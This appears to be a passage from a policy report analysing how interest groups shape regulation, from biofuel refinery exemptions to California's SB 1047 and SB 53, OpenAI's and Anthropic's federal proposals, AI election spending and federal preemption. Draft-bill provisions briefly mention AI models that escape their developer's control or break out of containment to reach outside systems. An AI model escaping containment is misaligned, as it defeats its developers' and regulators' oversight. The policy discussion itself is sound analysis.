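EPA based the 2022 denials on the argument that all refiners pay the same price for credits and recover it from their customers. If so, an exemption is a windfall, because the exempt refinery sells fuel at a price that includes the cost of credits it never buys. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the denials. It found too little evidence that the refineries recovered the full cost, and ruled that EPA had to consider more than compliance costs when judging hardship. The Supreme Court had also helped refineries in 2021, by allowing a new exemption even where an old one had lapsed.

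The August 2026 exemptions cover 1.76 billion credits. Ethanol credits reached $2.07 that day, up 16% from the previous Thursday. At that price, all the exempted credits would be worth about $3.6 billion, an average of $126 million for each of the 29 refineries. That sum is about 2 cents a gallon when spread over the roughly 173 billion gallons of fuel subject to the mandate, or $10 a year for a driver who buys 500 gallons. This closely matches the conditions under which Olson expected a small group to organize more readily than a large one, because each refinery has far more at stake than each driver.

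This time, however, both sides were concentrated and well organised. BIC Magazine describes a week of intense lobbying before the decision, with farm groups defending demand for their crops and refiners asking for relief. In March EPA said it wouldn't adjust the later volumes if its estimate of the exemptions proved wrong, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). In August it promised to propose such an adjustment. In KSCJ's *Grassley says EPA actions on ethanol recognize the importance of biofuels* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, where he counts 31,000 biofuel jobs, credits his own conversations with the White House. EPA's reversal is consistent with his claim, though he has reason to exaggerate his influence.

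The change would move about 770 million credits, worth some $1.6 billion at the same price, onto refiners without exemptions. The American Petroleum Institute, whose members include large refiners, objected to both the size of the exemptions and the transfer. BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026) reports that Geoff Cooper, head of another ethanol group, the Renewable Fuels Association, still considered most of the exemptions unjustified but welcomed the transfer. The transfer makes exemptions more acceptable to ethanol producers because other refiners would have to buy the fuel.

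Traders are another interest group. When EPA (2026) announced the exemptions, it complained that misleading reports had moved credit prices, and it raised the possibility of market manipulation.

An AI law with a hardship exemption would attract similar petitions. Its drafter should define hardship and decide in advance whether other companies must make up the exempted amount.

### Do interests explain votes?

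The best evidence from fuel policy comes from *Some Inconvenient Truths About Climate Change Policy* (2015), by Stephen Holland, Jonathan Hughes, Christopher Knittel and Nathan Parker. They estimated how much each American county would gain or lose under several policies, including the ethanol mandate and a cap on emissions with tradable permits. The alternatives to the cap cost 2.5 to 4 times as much for the same cut in emissions. But under those alternatives, many counties lost a little and a few gained a lot, by as much as $6,800 per person a year.

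They then looked at House of Representatives votes on a 2009 bill that would have capped emissions and weakened the ethanol mandate. Among districts with similar gains from a cap, representatives of those that gained more from the mandate were less likely to support the bill. Campaign contributions followed the same pattern. This is what Olson's theory predicts, but it is a correlation, and districts that grow a lot of corn differ from others in ways the comparison may miss.

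Interest groups can also change the design of a rule. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, traces how the United States regulated new coal power stations in the late 1970s. Under the earlier performance standard, a station could comply by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Congress then required a percentage cut in sulphur, which in practice meant fitting expensive scrubbers even to stations that burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported the change, as did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers. This is a historical reconstruction of one case, but AI legislators face a similar choice between a rule about results and a rule that favours one technology.

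### Who would gain from each AI duty

The next table applies the same reasoning to AI. Its entries are inferences from each group's business or aims, not records of the group's positions.

| Group | Likely to gain from | Likely to lose from |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Process duties they already meet, and a single national law | Compute caps, and official powers to stop a model |
| Smaller developers | High revenue and compute thresholds | Fixed costs, such as a yearly audit |
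| Evaluators and auditors | Any compulsory outside check | Rules that let developers check themselves |
| Chip and cloud sellers | A minimum amount of compute for safety work | A fixed cap on compute |
| Safety groups | Strong, enforceable rules of either kind | A weak federal law that overrides state laws |
| Research institutes | A research floor that outsiders can help to meet | A floor that counts only work inside the company |

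The public record on some of these groups is limited. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But CCIA also represents large technology companies, which would benefit from the same argument.

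Chip sellers have fought hardest over exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That lobbying is weak evidence of how Nvidia would treat a Californian cap on automated research. A share cap might hardly affect its sales, because a developer could use the same chips for something else.

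Research institutes could receive money under several proposals. Some of the scientists who want companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety are safety researchers themselves, so their field would benefit. They may be right that the spending is needed and also gain from it. Yandle's argument allows the same person to be both the Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it.

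### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two frontier AI bills show how a standard changed while companies lobbied over it. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No substantive limit |
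| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The fines alone differ greatly. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million for a model whose training compute cost $500 million, but it would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

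OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for amendments, mainly to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted several of them and dropped a plan for a new regulator, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and did not account for how people used them.

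Wiener wrote SB 53 with Newsom's veto of its predecessor in mind. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they followed the European code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the final law to lobbying by the technology industry. The loss of the audit and the tenfold cut in the maximum fine support that account, but a bill that had to satisfy Newsom would probably have become milder anyway.

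The bill lost both its limit on release and its volume mandate, the yearly audit. It kept a process standard that the largest companies already mostly met. Its history up to that point fits well with the prediction that developers prefer process duties.

### What OpenAI asks Congress for

It holds up less well in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to build on SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Most of the duties it lists are process standards: assessing severe risks, publishing frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. But OpenAI also wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the kind of duty California had dropped a year earlier.

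OpenAI wants the government both to require more testing and to pay for more testers. Once CAISI, the federal testing centre, had enough staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could also give grants to organisations that develop assessments.

Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

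OpenAI's position makes sense as a bargain. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $2 million audit would cost 0.01% of that revenue, while a conflicting law in one large state or an order to withdraw its best model could cost far more. OpenAI may also simply believe that audits work, and the blueprint is consistent with either motive.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposals moved in the opposite direction between June and October. In June, the company called for mandatory independent evaluation of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and for government power to block dangerous releases. According to Quartz, it also proposed that fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue and that Congress leave state laws alone unless it passed a law at least as rigorous.

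In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Only the Commerce Department could block a model under the bill, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out other harms, such as fraud.

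Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" overall, but warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Factories in Gujarat had a similar arrangement with their auditors before the state's reform.

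The strongest criticism came from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Calvin's two main objections, each of which makes the other worse. The bill would stop states from suspending a model, leaving that power to the federal government. It would also make the federal power very hard to use, since officials would have to show that nothing short of suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that people would have less protection against catastrophes than under existing law. A year earlier, Encode and Anthropic had both supported SB 53.

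Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied at length, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He described the draft as a translation of the June proposals, which didn't contain everything the company wanted. His answers to the main criticisms were:

- Anthropic would rewrite the override so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating shutdown.
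- Courts should apply a meaningful test before halting a model, but not one so strict that nobody could ever use the power.
- The thresholds for harm came from Californian law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- The company was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

Cimino also pointed to improvements in the draft. It would let a court halt a model that only the developer's own staff used, and would require a report whenever a model broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz accepts that the first is a big improvement, but argues that the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the summer, wouldn't have met the harm thresholds.

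Anthropic has an unusual reason to fear official discretion. The Pentagon banned it in February 2026, and in June the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company with that history might want judges to control the power to stop a model even if it cared only about safety. But the same history would also give a company that cared only about profit a reason to weaken that power, so the text of a bill doesn't show which motive is behind it.

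### Money in the 2026 elections

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 over a year lobbying in California to promote the building of data centres, so not all of its lobbying concerns safety law.

Election spending was much larger, and two networks of political committees dominated it. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national regulation. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not use the money for elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million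 Midterm Fight*, which predate the results of two races that the networks' candidates contested.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so the higher success rate on the left doesn't show that its money worked better. Both networks spent heavily on a single Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost. His defeat shows that an author of AI legislation can attract a lot of hostile money. It also cost the winning side money, because opposition among OpenAI's employees led Brockman to abandon a second $25 million donation. Meta, which had put $65 million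 into politics, took back $25 million.

Winning candidates didn't always adopt their sponsors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. On the other side, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener won a seat in Congress.

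The spending is good evidence of whether donors want more or less regulation and who they think should write it, but it gives almost no indication of whether they prefer a required amount of testing to a limit on failures. That choice will come up in committee, where most of the people following it closely will have money at stake.

### One national law or fifty

The longest-running fight is over whether federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then pursued the same goal without legislation. His December order set up a task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission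 asked for comments on its view that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation.

The industry argues that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster as a result. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is best read as lobbying, and it doesn't subtract the harm that the state laws might have prevented.

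The leading bill in Congress has moved away from the industry's position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah with his own AI bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November, Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would let stricter state laws remain in force. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

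Under a federal floor, the choice of instrument matters because two safety plans are harder to rank than two quantities of the same thing. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gave them 48, California's rule would clearly be stricter. If federal law required a yearly audit and California required 15% of research to go to safety, a court would have to decide whether the two were comparable. Congress could reduce litigation over such comparisons by listing the duties that states may add to.

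Democrats will control both houses from January, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. These obstacles favour those who prefer the status quo. They both help and hurt companies that dislike state laws, because states can keep legislating while Congress argues.

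### Evaluators, developers and the prediction

If evaluators and developers simply followed their commercial interests, evaluators would lobby for required amounts of testing and developers for process duties. The table compares this prediction with what some of them have asked for.

| Who | What they have asked for | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
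| OpenAI | A compulsory yearly audit and federal tests before release | No |
| Anthropic | Regular outside evaluation of the developer and its models | Partly: it is compulsory, but the amount is vague |
| Anthropic | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model does AI research | No: it is a fixed quantity of time |
| AVERI | A wider definition of a large developer, and monitoring of automated research | No |
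| Apollo Research | Reports to governments on how much research companies have automated | No |

Both developers also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, California's two laws on outside verifiers. Supporting SB 813 carried little risk of new obligations for them, because it is voluntary for developers.

The evaluators in the table asked for information and wider coverage, and the METR employee who testified in California talked about independence. None of them asked for a minimum number of test days or runs. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because it rests on a few statements by research organisations. Commercial audit firms have more to gain from a guaranteed quantity of work, and they haven't yet stated a position publicly. Evaluators that are already short of staff would also gain little from extra demand.

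OpenAI and Anthropic both accept compulsory checks, including some fixed quantities, but try to limit who can act on the results. OpenAI would let CAISI test a model but not block it. Anthropic would let the government block a model, but only through one department and one court. Both companies want federal law to replace at least some state rules.

Auditors and developers could become allies under a law that requires an audit every year but lets the developer choose the auditor. Auditors would have guaranteed customers and developers would have a lenient examiner, so both would have reason to defend the law. Safety groups might help to pass it because a compulsory audit sounds strict. No such coalition is visible yet, but Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028 and will create an industry that depends on them. A legislature that copies the Illinois requirement could schedule a review of it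 after the first two or three rounds of audits, while the industry is still small.
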